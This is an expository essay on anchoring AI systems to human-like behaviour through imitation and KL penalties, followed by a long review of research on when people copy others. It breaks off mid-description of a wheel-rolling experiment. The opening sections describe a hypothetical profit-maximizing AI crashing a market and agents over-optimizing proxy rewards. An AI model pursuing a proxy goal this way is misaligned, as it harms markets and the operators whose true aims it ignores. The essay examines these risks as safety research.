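# Imitation as a limit on how hard an AI pursues its goals

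## The argument and the terms it needs

Several proposals for making capable AI less dangerous would keep an AI system's behaviour close to what people would plausibly do. Some let the system choose only among actions that a person might take. Others allow any action but penalise the system more the further it departs from human patterns of behaviour. Under both, the system still pursues a goal, though less hard than it could. The reasoning starts from the observation that people pick up much of their behaviour by copying one another and seldom search through every possible plan for the most effective one.

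Suppose an AI's operators want it to make money on the stock market. An unrestricted maximizer would estimate the profit from every sequence of orders it could send, then carry out the most profitable one. The worry is that, because its goal covers only profit, it would do this even if the orders crashed the market. The example comes from MIRI's *New paper*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, announced work by its researcher Jessica Taylor.

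Now suppose the operators give the same system a list of possible trades, each weighted by how likely a human trader would be to make it, and have it draw at random, using those weights, from the more profitable part of the list. The system still seeks profit, and it may well do better than a typical trader. But a scheme that no trader would think of has almost no weight, so the system will almost never choose it. The drawback is that some of the schemes it misses would have been harmless and very profitable.

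### Policies, rewards and training

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When prices fall, for example, a human trader has some chance of waiting, some chance of selling, and a very small chance of doing anything else. A model that learns to predict and reproduce such choices is an imitator, and the people it copies are its demonstrators. The base policy, written β, is the policy that designers keep an agent close to, usually a model of what people would do. An agent that pursues a reward under this limit is an anchored agent.

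A reward rarely captures everything people want. Trading profit is a proxy reward, a score that the operators can measure and that approximates their wishes. Their true utility would also cover the health of the market, compliance with the law, and much else that nobody has written down. The proxy and the true utility usually agree over the ordinary range of behaviour and diverge at the extremes. *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory, whose output tends to rise with its usefulness to the owner, but at extreme levels of output the factory is probably harming the owner.

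Language models are trained in two stages that fit these terms closely. In the first, the model learns to predict human text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that a person wrote. A model that samples from these predictions, one word at a time, is an imitator of the people who wrote the text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or takes actions, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes language models before this second stage as dynamical systems rather than optimizers; they need further training to act as optimizers.

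The reward in the second stage is often a model too, which developers fit to people's judgments of which of two answers is better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the resulting problem, in which the agent maximizes the proxy reward while keeping its average divergence from the base policy under a ceiling. The "gold" reward, which encodes people's actual preferences, is never observed. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that all cutting-edge language models of the time were reinforcement learners tied to a purely predictive base policy.

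### KL divergence

The usual measure of departure from a base policy is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. It builds on the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an action is under the agent than under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the agent's own actions:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / β(a) )

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, β(a) is the probability of a under the base policy, and the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

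Suppose a trader can place only two kinds of order, an ordinary one and an unusual one. People place the unusual order once in a hundred times, while the agent places it half the time.

| Action | Base policy β | Agent π | Density ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.505 | −0.68 |
| Unusual order | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 | 3.91 |

The agent takes each action half the time, so the divergence is half of −0.68 plus half of 3.91, or 1.61 nats. If the agent matched the base policy exactly, both ratios would be 1, so their logarithms and the divergence would be 0.

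Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the result in a way that matters a great deal for safety. If the unusual order becomes rarer among people while the agent still places it half the time, the divergence rises, reaching 6.2 nats when the human rate is one in a million. At a rate of zero, the density ratio has no upper limit and the divergence is infinite, so no finite reward could make up for the penalty. The reversed measure, KL(β‖π), would start at 0.64 nats and never pass 0.69, because it averages over what people do, and people hardly ever place the order that causes the concern. The measure that designers use also penalizes dropping a human habit much less than taking up a non-human one, since an agent that gives up the unusual order altogether has a divergence of just 0.01 nats.

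The penalty is infinite only when β is exactly zero, and a learned imitator may assign a small positive probability instead. Cohen and colleagues construct a two-action case in which a trusted person never takes the second action but the imitator gives it a small probability. An agent that matches the imitator perfectly then has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

### Goal-directedness and optimization strength

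People who worry about AI "pursuing goals too hard" may mean either goal-directedness or optimization strength. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal explains what an agent does. Optimization strength is how improbable the results would have been without the agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the first into a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their method takes a candidate goal and, for every level of success an agent could have at it, finds the most random policy that reaches this level. It then asks which of these policies best predicts what the agent actually does, and subtracts the score of a pure guess. For a single choice among n actions, goal-directedness is the largest value of

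E[ ln p(a) − ln(1/n) ],

where p runs over that family of policies and the average is over the agent's actions.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. A guesser who gives the two directions even odds has an average log-probability of −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best goal-based prediction scores −0.50, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese reaches the maximum, 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the cheese's position makes its movements just as predictable. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer measures. Any policy without randomness looks perfectly goal-directed with respect to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with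 respect to the text it writes.

Tests on language models must also account for the possibility that a model fails at a task because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal. They measured each model's abilities on small subtasks, worked out how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and placed its actual performance on a scale from 0 (random choice) to 1 (full use). In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks whose heights it could measure only with noise. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several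 times, but then measured each only once. Most models fell short of 1 on at least some tasks, and encouragement in the prompt helped only a little.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also studied a model's internal activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate grid mazes, and trained classifiers to reconstruct from its activations a rough map of where it and the goal were. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Many failures are therefore more consistent with the model misjudging where things were than with its lacking the goal. However, the classifiers were imprecise, and simple interventions on the activations did not reliably change the model's moves, so it remains unclear whether the internal map causes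 them.

Hägele and colleagues ran models many times on the same questions and measured how much of the error came from inconsistency between runs, and how much from a consistent tendency towards the same wrong result. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the inconsistent share became. This is evidence against a single mistaken goal causing those errors, but it is little help in explaining the runs that succeeded. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not hold for current ones.

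Optimization strength has an older definition. In Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the writer on AI risk Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference and asking how likely an outcome at least as good would be in the absence of any optimizer. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability gives the strength in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews such measures, works through a case with eight outcomes. Reaching the second best means hitting a target that covers two of the eight, a chance of one in four if all are equally likely, and so two bits. The post replaces the even odds with a default distribution: what would happen if the agent did nothing, or took some default action. For an anchored agent the natural default is the base policy, and optimization strength becomes

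−log₂( probability under β of a result at least as good ).

One reader of that post objected with an example of two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. The objection is fair if the measure is supposed to capture effort or skill. For an anchor, though, the relevant quantity is how far the result lies outside usual human behaviour, which the bits do track.

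KL divergence is often used as a proxy for optimization strength, but the two can differ. An agent that always takes the best action, which people take one time in a hundred, scores 6.6 bits on both. An agent that always takes the worst action, which people take just as rarely, has the same KL divergence but an optimization strength of zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also found a difference in practice when comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning tended to achieve less optimization for the same KL divergence.

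Two imaginary trading agents show that an agent can be high in goal-directedness and low in optimization strength, or the reverse. The first has the goal of holding no shares overnight. It sells everything before the market closes every day, as human traders do on 95 days in 100. The goal perfectly predicts whether it sells or holds, so its goal-directedness is at the maximum of 0.69 nats. Its optimization strength is only 0.07 bits, because people nearly always get the same result. The second agent has a fault that makes it pick at random between two kinds of order. People use one of them once in a thousand times, and it happens to pay far better. No goal predicts the agent's choices better than chance, so its goal-directedness is zero. But on half its trades it gets a result that had one chance in a thousand under the base policy. Each of those results counts as ten bits of optimization,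 so its average is about five bits.

An anchor would stop the faulty agent, which makes the rare order 500 times more likely than people do, but would barely constrain the tidy one. The anchor limits optimization strength, but it doesn't limit goal-directedness where the demonstrators were goal-directed themselves.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case for anchoring an AI to human behaviour runs as follows.

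1. People mostly copy. They acquire the greater part of their behaviour by social learning, that is, by observing and imitating others, and much less by individual learning, through their own trial, error or reasoning.
2. Copying limits how hard people optimize. Someone who works with methods taken over from others seldom arrives at the extreme plans that an open search would turn up.
3. An AI that draws on human-like actions inherits the limit. If its base policy is a good model of people, then plans that people would not come up with are as improbable for the AI as they are for them.
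4. A bounded departure keeps harm bounded. If people would take some ruinous action one time in a million, and the agent may make no action more than ten times likelier than people do, then the agent takes it at most one time in 100,000.
5. The loss of capability is bearable. An anchored agent still does enough useful work that developers would choose it over an unrestricted one.

The first two premises are claims about humans, and psychology and anthropology can test them. The third extends them to machines. The fourth is mathematical and does not depend on the first two, because it holds for any base policy that rarely does serious harm, whatever the reason.

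The argument needs the fifth premise because perfect imitation would be safe but would give up most of what developers want from advanced AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect a model trained purely to imitate people to become more capable than they are. To do better, an agent has to depart somewhat from what those people would do, and every departure loses some of the protection that the fourth premise offers. Cohen and colleagues accept that anchoring limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, since it rules out optimal policies, but still call it a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic ones.

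## When people copy and when they work things out for themselves

Someone who finds mushrooms in a wood can taste them one at a time or eat the ones the neighbours eat. Copying the neighbours takes less effort and carries less risk, but those advantages alone don't establish that evolution made people mostly copy. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model in which copying takes less effort than learning alone and still leaves nobody better off. The mushroom example comes from *Model 18*, an online tutorial on cultural evolution that rebuilds Rogers's model.

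### Rogers's model in numbers

Rogers modelled a population of individual learners, who find out for themselves what works, and copiers, who do whatever a random member of the previous generation did. At any time one behaviour is correct. Everyone has a baseline fitness of 1, and the correct behaviour adds another 1. Suppose individual learners always find it, but learning lowers their fitness by 0.4, so they score 1.6. Copying doesn't lower fitness, but one time in five the environment changes between generations, and then everything the previous generation did is wrong.

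A copier's average score is therefore

1 + 0.8 × (share of the previous generation that was correct).

The first copier among individual learners scores 1.8 because everyone in the previous generation was correct. It therefore leaves more offspring than the individual learners do. As copiers spread, they copy one another more often, and some of what they learn dates from before the last change.

| Share of copiers | Share of the population that is correct | Copier's average score | Individual learner's score |
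|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100% | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| 62.5% | 75% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 56% | 1.44 | 1.60 |

Copiers stop spreading when they make up 62.5 percent of the population. At that point, three quarters of all people are correct, a copier is correct 60 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.8), and copiers and people who work things out for themselves both score 1.6. Everyone would also score 1.6 if nobody copied, which is why the result is called Rogers's paradox.

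A more stable environment would not raise the average score. If the environment changed only one time in ten, the share of copiers would rise to 83 percent, but everyone would still score 1.6, because individual learners always score 1.6 and the two types coexist only when their scores match. Copiers gain a lasting advantage only if the environment never changes. *Rogers’ Paradox*, a textbook chapter, describes a model that also penalises wrong behaviour. In that model, about half the population ends up copying, again with no gain in average fitness.

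So most of a population can be copiers even though copying brings it no average benefit. Laland (2004) concluded from models of this kind that indiscriminate copying is not adaptive, and that real individuals must copy selectively and sometimes sample the environment for themselves. According to *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, indiscriminate copying arguably accounts for only a very small minority of social learning by people and animals outside the laboratory.

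Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda modelled selective copying in 2007. Their critical social learner copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour is wrong. With the numbers above, a critical learner who joins Rogers's mixed population copies the correct behaviour 60 percent of the time and loses 0.4 by learning alone the other 40 percent, for an average score of 1.84. Both existing types score lower, so critical learners take over. After that, everyone in the previous generation has learned the correct behaviour, and copying fails only when the environment has changed. The average score is then 2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.92, which is 20 percent more than in Rogers's population.

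This calculation assumes that individual learning never fails, and that people notice without effort when a copied behaviour is wrong. If individual learning can fail, critical learning can look even better. *Model 18* uses default values under which individual learning succeeds half the time and lowers the learner's score by 0.2, and the environment stays the same nine times in ten. Individual learners then average 1.3, while a population of critical learners averages about 1.87, because each generation inherits the correct solutions that earlier ones found. The assumption about checking matters more. In the first example, the whole gain would disappear if checking lowered the score by 0.32, and for many real behaviours, such as a diet or an investment plan, it takes years to find out whether they work.

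In that first example, four in five critical learners keep what they copied, but all of them would have dropped it if it had failed.

### A tournament of learning strategies

These models compare two or three strategies that the modellers chose. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) reported a tournament open to anyone, with a prize of €10,000. Entrants wrote rules for when and how a simulated agent should learn. Most of the 104 entries came from academics, but two British school pupils came tenth.

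The simulated world held 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours paid little, a few paid a great deal, and the payoffs changed from time to time. Agents began life knowing nothing, and in each round every agent made one of three moves:

- INNOVATE taught the agent a random new behaviour, along with its exact payoff.
- OBSERVE showed it what one or more other agents were doing in that round and roughly what they earned. Either piece of information could be wrong.
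- EXPLOIT performed a behaviour that the agent already knew. Only this move earned anything.

An agent therefore received no payoff in a round it spent on either kind of learning. In every round an agent had a one in fifty chance of dying, and if it died, another agent's offspring took its place. Agents with higher average payoffs over their lives were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring nearly always inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of the simulation.

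The winning strategy, discountmachine, entered by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by copying (OBSERVE). Most theory at the time had predicted that a mixture of copying and learning alone would win. Four of the top six strategies used OBSERVE for at least 95 percent of their learning. When the organisers rewrote discountmachine so that it could learn only on its own (INNOVATE), it came last among the ten finalists. In direct contests between the two versions, the innovating one established itself only when every payoff had a 50 percent chance of changing in each round.

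Copying won because agents who were earning chose the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who watched them saw a selection of good behaviours. Copying saved no time, since both ways of learning took one round, and 53 percent of OBSERVE moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw.

The organisers drew payoffs from an exponential distribution, so the size of this effect is easy to calculate. If the average behaviour has a payoff of 10, then INNOVATE yields 10 on average, while the better of two random behaviours averages 15 and the best of three about 18. An agent that copies someone who had only two behaviours to choose from can therefore expect 50% more than it would get by innovating. Rendell also ran simulations in which copiers could not benefit from other agents' choices, and copying performed poorly in them. Rendell, Boyd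 and colleagues (2011) noted in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* that copying was worthwhile even when it gave no information about the payoff.

The best strategies were also careful about timing. They spent few rounds on learning and concentrated these in periods when payoffs had just dropped. The top two estimated what a known behaviour was still worth by

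expected payoff = w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i),

where w is the payoff that the agent recorded i rounds ago, p is the estimated chance per round that a payoff changes, and m is the average payoff of all behaviours. If a behaviour paid 30 ten rounds ago, the average is 10 and p is 0.05, the estimate is about 22. The older the information, the closer the estimate comes to the average. These agents copied nearly all of what they knew, but they worked out for themselves which of it to use and when to look again.

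As in Rogers's model, copiers depended on others. The better a strategy did in the tournament, the worse a population did when all its members used it. Strategies that never innovated relied on their competitors' discoveries and on copying errors, which occasionally introduced a new behaviour. Without such errors, a population of pure copiers could not keep its payoffs high.

The 2011 analysis also found that populations that copied more knew more behaviours but performed fewer of them, since their members concentrated on the most rewarding ones. They could fall back on the rest when conditions changed.

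How far these results apply to people depends on whether people also usually perform the best behaviour they know. The simulated agents had a record of the payoff for every behaviour they knew. People often have no such record, and those who act from habit or to please others give copiers a poorer selection of behaviour to learn from.

### Copying in the laboratory

In experiments, people copy others, but less than would maximize their earnings. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information in lab studies* (Cruz y Celis Peniche, 2026) cites a 2021 review by Olivier Morin and colleagues that documented 45 cases of this "social information waste" across five experimental tasks.

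In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, for example, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) gave a quiz to 269 people in online groups of up to ten. It had 100 questions with two possible answers each. For any question, players could choose an answer themselves or click "Ask Someone Else" and take another player's answer. Asking was free, and players who scored over 85 percent received $20 on top of their $10 fee.

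On the last 60 questions, players asked someone else 9 percent of the time when they knew nothing useful about the others. The rate rose to 15 percent when they could look up the others' scores, and to 13.5 percent when they could see only how often the group had copied each player earlier, when scores were visible. Of the 225 people who finished, 68 never copied, another 87 copied on fewer than ten questions, and only 19 copied on more than half.

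When people copied and could see scores, they picked the highest scorer available 94 percent of the time. In the groups that had information about success, people who copied more also scored higher. This suggests that the others copied too little, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because it rests on differences between individuals and the groups with that information did not reliably outscore the groups without it. The button for copying avoids the word "copying" because players of an earlier version complained that it sounded like cheating on a test.

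Nearly all experiments of this kind had used Western participants. In *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (2015), Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues gave the same task to 292 students in four groups: British students, Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain, students in Hong Kong, and students in Chao Zhou, a fairly traditional city in mainland China. The students designed a virtual arrowhead by choosing its height, width, thickness, shape and colour, and earned money according to how well it performed in hunts. They played three seasons of 30 hunts each. Before every hunt except the first of a season, they could adjust their design or copy one of five demonstrators, whose scores were shown on the screen. The demonstrators had all worked alone, so students always had someone worth copying who had not copied others.

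In the first two seasons, the odds that a mainland student would copy on a given hunt were 2.2 times those for a British student. The Hong Kong students and the recent migrants copied about as often as the British. In the second season, students who copied more tended to score higher in all four groups, so the mainland students were making better use of the chance to copy.

Mainland students had about twice the odds of copying that British participants had, but they still worked alone on most hunts. The regression coefficients for the first season imply that British men copied on about 14 percent of hunts and British women on 19 percent, compared with 26 percent for mainland men and 33 percent for mainland women.

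The comparison shows that the tendency to copy varies between groups and can shift quickly, since students from China's largest cities resembled the British after a year or two in Britain. Mesoudi and colleagues attribute this to Western influence, but that is a guess. A questionnaire on individualism did not predict who copied, and the mainland sample was 73 students in one city.

In their third season, the best design changed three times without warning. Copying then risks picking up outdated designs, so theory predicted that people would copy less. Instead, the mainland students copied as often as before, and everyone else copied more. People may copy when they are unsure. In *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, Morishita and Suzuki (2026) review much other evidence that people lean on others when they have little confidence in their own judgment,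 though some stick with their own view regardless. They also report that people prefer to learn from partners who behave consistently, even though partners who try many things produce more new information.

#### Does perceived risk explain the shortfall?

It is unclear why people copy too little in experiments. One idea is that they regard information from others as risky. Cruz y Celis Peniche tested this idea in early 2026 with the Farming Game, an online experiment with 240 British adults. In the first phase, participants learned about two crops with uncertain yields. One group planted the crops themselves and saw the results. A second group chose which of two other players to follow and saw what that player earned. A third group did the same but also saw signs of each player's wealth, which ranged from a basket to an industrial harvester. All groups saw the same yields, in random order.

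In the second phase, participants named the crop they thought was better, then chose 20 times between planting it and taking a guaranteed amount. Those who had watched other players did not take the guaranteed amount significantly more often than those who had learned alone, so the results don't show that people distrust what they learn from others. Relative to people who had learned alone, their odds of planting the crop were 5 percent lower if they had only watched other players and 27 percent higher if they had also seen signs of wealth.

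The estimates are imprecise, however. For the comparison without signs of wealth, the 95 percent interval runs from 39 percent lower odds to 51 percent higher, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Participants also had little social information, because the other players were anonymous and did nothing but farm. And because the experiment assigned people to a way of learning, it did not measure how much they would have copied given the choice. The experiment makes distrust a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

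Cruz y Celis Peniche suggests that boredom may be part of the answer. In the earlier experiments, participants typically got to play the game only when they explored for themselves, so copying was less fun. The Farming Game was equally entertaining for all groups, and the groups did not differ, which fits this idea but does not test it. If the idea is right, people's reluctance to copy in experiments is weak evidence of what they do at work, where trying things out is often tedious or expensive.

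### Copying in programming contests

People behave differently when the task is hard and they can build on other people's work. Between 1998 and 2012, the software company MathWorks ran 19 week-long online contests in which people wrote programs for problems too complex to solve exactly in the time available. For most of each contest, every entry and its score were public, and anyone could copy an entry, change it and submit the result. The prizes were small, such as T-shirts, so people competed for reputation.

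*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) compared the code of all 47,967 entries. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8 percent of them. Two entries to the same contest shared 200 lines on average, against 8 for entries to different contests, so the shared programming language doesn't explain the overlap. People copied the leader most, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the program leading at the time. Some of the old lines were presumably the entrants' own, since they could submit as often as they liked, but the contrast with the quiz is still very large.

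Miu and colleagues distinguished tweaks, small changes to the leading entry, from leaps, entries that resemble it very little. Tweaks were two to three times as common as leaps, but among entries that took the lead, they outnumbered leaps by 16 to 1. A tweak was therefore about five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. Most leaps did badly, and some did extremely badly.

Successful leaps improved the score by an average of 0.0033 on a scale common to all contests, eleven times the 0.0003 average for successful tweaks. There were 16 successful tweaks for every successful leap, so by a rough estimate leaps made up about 6 percent of the advances but contributed around 40 percent of the total improvement. The figures have large spreads, and the 40 percent share could easily be higher or lower. Still, the estimate suggests that departures from common practice can be important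 even when they are rare.

The leaps also involved copying. Successful leaps drew on slightly more recent entries than successful tweaks did, which suggests that people often made a leap by putting old code to a new use. Ninety percent of entries had five or fewer immediate sources, but when each line is traced back to its first appearance, an average entry combined material from 49 earlier entries. By the end of a contest, the best program scored on average 40 times better than the first, so copying with selection can act as an optimizer.

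*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* found that individual entrants in these contests ranged continuously from near-pure copiers to near-pure innovators, with low success at both ends. The best entrants copied the leader, added ideas of their own, and varied how much they did of each. This is close to what the critical social learner would do, except that these entrants improved on solutions that already worked instead of waiting for them to fail.

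The contests suited copying unusually well because every solution came with an exact score and copying it took no skill. A cook who wants to copy another cook's sauce has no such score to go by and needs skill to reproduce it. But cooks, engineers and lawyers also start from other people's recipes, designs and contracts, and they have had far longer than a week to accumulate them.

### Copying steps that do nothing

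Children sometimes copy more than is useful, which psychologists call overimitation. A child who has watched an adult tap a box before opening it may tap it too, although the tap does nothing. Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil examined this behavior in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007). *Model 18* cites their work for the view that children are almost compulsive imitators, and adds that adolescents and adults experiment more and try to improve on what they learned when young. On this account, experiments with adults study people who have already done much of their copying.

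Adults also overimitate, in a looser sense, when they copy successful people in matters that have nothing to do with that success. Cruz y Celis Peniche gives the example of athletes who advertise underwear.

*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why such credulity might be useful. It reports a second tournament, with 51 entries, which added a move called REFINE. An agent that refined a behaviour gave up a round of earnings to raise the behaviour's payoff, and others could then copy the improved version. Refining did not generally benefit the individual, since everyone else got the improvement without having to refine the behaviour themselves. Some strategies still refined under narrow conditions that made it worthwhile, and in 60 percent of the simulations that allowed it, behaviour reached the highest possible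 level of refinement.

The best strategy depended on how refined behaviour already was. Where it was still crude, strategies that refined selectively did better. Where it was highly refined, a simple rule of observing once and repeating that behaviour for life could beat them. By then, almost anything an agent could copy was better than anything it could discover alone, so time spent choosing between the two was wasted. Cownden and Lillicrap won again, with a strategy that refined behaviour while refinement was low and stopped once it estimated that refinement was high.

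Miu and colleagues suggest that people live in such a highly refined world and may copy so trustingly because of it. That explains trust in whole behaviours better than it explains overimitation. Behaviours in the tournament had no separate steps, so agents could not copy useless steps. Explaining overimitation would also require assuming that people usually can't tell which steps matter, so copying all of them is the safe choice. This is plausible for bread or medicine, but much less so for tapping a box. The simulation also assumed that refining a behaviour always improves it, which makes trusting whatever has been handed down look better than it otherwise would.

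### Learning when to copy

In the models above, individuals inherit strategies such as "copy the majority". Researchers have described at least 26 such strategies. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that people instead acquire them through ordinary reward learning, the same process by which they learn that ripe fruit tastes good.

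In their model, a person who is deciding whether to hunt rabbit or deer gives each option a value that depends on its features. For the rabbit this is

value = (size of the rabbit × weight for size) + (share of others who hunt rabbit × weight for others' choices).

After the hunt, the person compares the result with what they expected and adjusts both weights. If following the crowd keeps turning out well, the weight on others' choices rises, and the person becomes more likely to follow the majority in other situations too. If it keeps turning out badly, that weight becomes negative and the person starts to avoid what the majority does. Someone whose weight is near zero ignores what other people choose.

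Schultner and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, 285 participants chose repeatedly between coloured squares, one of which paid better, while seeing what others had chosen. The majority favoured the better square for half the participants and the worse one for the rest. Everyone then chose between two new squares that paid equally well. On the first of these choices, 92 percent of the people who had seen the majority favour the better square followed the majority, compared with 30 percent of the others. In a second experiment, participants saw what others had earned instead of what they had chosen, and the pattern was the same. In simulations, agents that learned this way ended up copying the majority or copying successful individuals, depending on their environment.

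A short run of rewards can therefore turn most people into conformists or contrarians, at least for the next choice. This could help explain why people differ so much in how often they copy, and perhaps why the Chinese students in Britain resembled the British, although nobody has tested that. It does not show that people's everyday habits of copying arose this way. The model allows for an initial preference for the majority, whose origin still needs explaining, and a task with coloured squares is very different from learning a trade. Morishita and Suzuki consider the account promising but say it needs more evidence.

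The finding raises a problem for the premise. If people copy because copying has been rewarded, they will stop when something else is rewarded more. Copying would then be one way people pursue what they want, and would not by itself hold them back.

### How far the premise holds

The quiz and the programming contests seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. The quiz measures how often people chose to rely on someone else, while the contests measure how much of what people produced came from earlier work. Someone who copies a 200-line program and spends an hour working out how to change three lines has produced a program that is 98.5 percent copied, even though they spent nearly all of that hour working things out for themselves.

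"People mostly copy" is probably true of adults at skilled work, in the sense that most of the content of their work is copied. The contests are the only direct measurement of this here, and they are an extreme case, but the theory also supports it. A newcomer can seldom match alone a method that earlier generations have improved, so it makes sense to start from that method. In most of the experiments, however, people did not usually choose to copy. Adults who face a small, new problem with quick feedback prefer to try things for themselves, even when copying would work better and even in the group that copied most.

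People copy more when they are unsure, when they can see who is doing well, when the existing solutions are too elaborate to reinvent, and when copying has worked for them before. They rely on themselves when exploring is easy or enjoyable and when they trust their own judgment. These conditions can change, so a trader who has lost money by following the market may well stop following it.

The argument for anchoring an AI to human behaviour can rest on the weaker premise that people take most of their methods from others. The evidence contradicts the stronger premise that people are disposed to copy and follow custom instead of choosing their own plans. Even the competitors that copied most in the tournament compared the behaviours they knew and performed the one they expected to work best.

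## Whether copying is what limits human ambition

If people resemble the best agents in the tournament, copying gives them methods but doesn't moderate what they want. The second premise therefore needs a stronger claim, that people also copy how they choose and plan. Elias Schmied makes that claim in *Social agency*, an essay written in January 2023 and published three years later.

### Planning as a copied habit

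Schmied says many AI researchers assume that a mind starts with reflexes, builds them into rules of thumb, and ends up with a general ability to plan for any goal. Schmied doubts that people have such an ability, and thinks that what they call planning is a collection of separate habits, learned from others and triggered by particular situations.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, described ordering a cake as planning, in which the brain uses its model of the world to find the action that leads to cake. Schmied asks how a brain could learn this by itself. If the cake comes a week after the order, the pleasure arrives too late for the brain to link it to the order rather than to everything else that happened that week. Schmied's simpler explanation is that Byrnes had picked up from other people the habit of ordering food in advance. Schmied also likes cake, but had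 never thought of ordering food a week ahead.

In the same way, school-leavers look at colleges because that is normal at their age. Startup founders take on a role that brings status if they succeed. The role comes with a story about pursuing a goal and with habits such as working hard and asking for help. Schmied argues that people look goal-directed because habits of pursuing goals made some people successful and others copied those people. After thousands of years of this, most of the habits available to copy look purposeful.

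The evidence is mostly introspective. Whenever Schmied examined an impulse that looked like long-term planning, it turned out to be a simple pattern triggered by the immediate context. But introspection is a poor guide to where a habit came from, because people who had learned to plan by trial and error and had done it for years would probably also notice only familiar routines. Schmied also points out that most drug addicts do not make long-term plans to get drugs, which is odd if planning serves whatever people want most.

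Schmied calls the essay a "braindump", says it hedges less than it should, and admits knowing little about the relevant fields. The essay also offers a weaker version of its claim, in which people do some real planning but rely heavily on learned ideas of what a sensible plan looks like. For example, someone can imagine a dream job, feel motivated by it and work backwards to the first step.

One reader objected by describing a plan of their own. To live in Britain, they compared visas, worked out where they had to be and when, asked a supervisor for a particular graduation date, estimated their chance of success from other applicants' reports, and wrote the application to suit the officials' scoring rubric. Schmied replied that the reader must have absorbed these facts and methods out of a wish to be a diligent or clever person. That may explain where the parts of the plan came from, but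 it doesn't explain how the reader fitted them together, because nobody else had the same dates, supervisor and travel plans.

Another reader argued that a person alone in a room with a deck of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at it. Schmied agreed, but said people can learn alone only when results come quickly. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* gives experimental evidence of such learning, reporting that people with no example to follow planned and built baskets, and that those who worked alone improved their designs on later attempts. With this concession, Schmied's argument no longer covers much of what people worry about in AI, since a trader or a hacker also gets quick results.

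Even for slow goals, Schmied treats copying more as the source of ambition than as a limit on it. Schmied imagines an animal as intelligent as a person but with less built-in desire for approval, and guesses that it would become very good at meeting its immediate needs but never develop general planning. If that is right, people have long-term ambitions because they grew up among ambitious people. In a note from 2026, Schmied adds that language models pursue coherent goals in complicated coding tasks because they imitate human planning and later training reinforces the patterns that work.

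### Optimization without understanding

Copying can also produce very good results that nobody involved understands. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues demonstrated this. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that students could set to one of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. Wheels roll faster when the weights are close to the axle, and they get a better start when the centre of mass begins higher up.

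The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone except the first person in a chain began by seeing the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Students' pay depended on their own results and the next person's. Afterwards, they looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would finish first.

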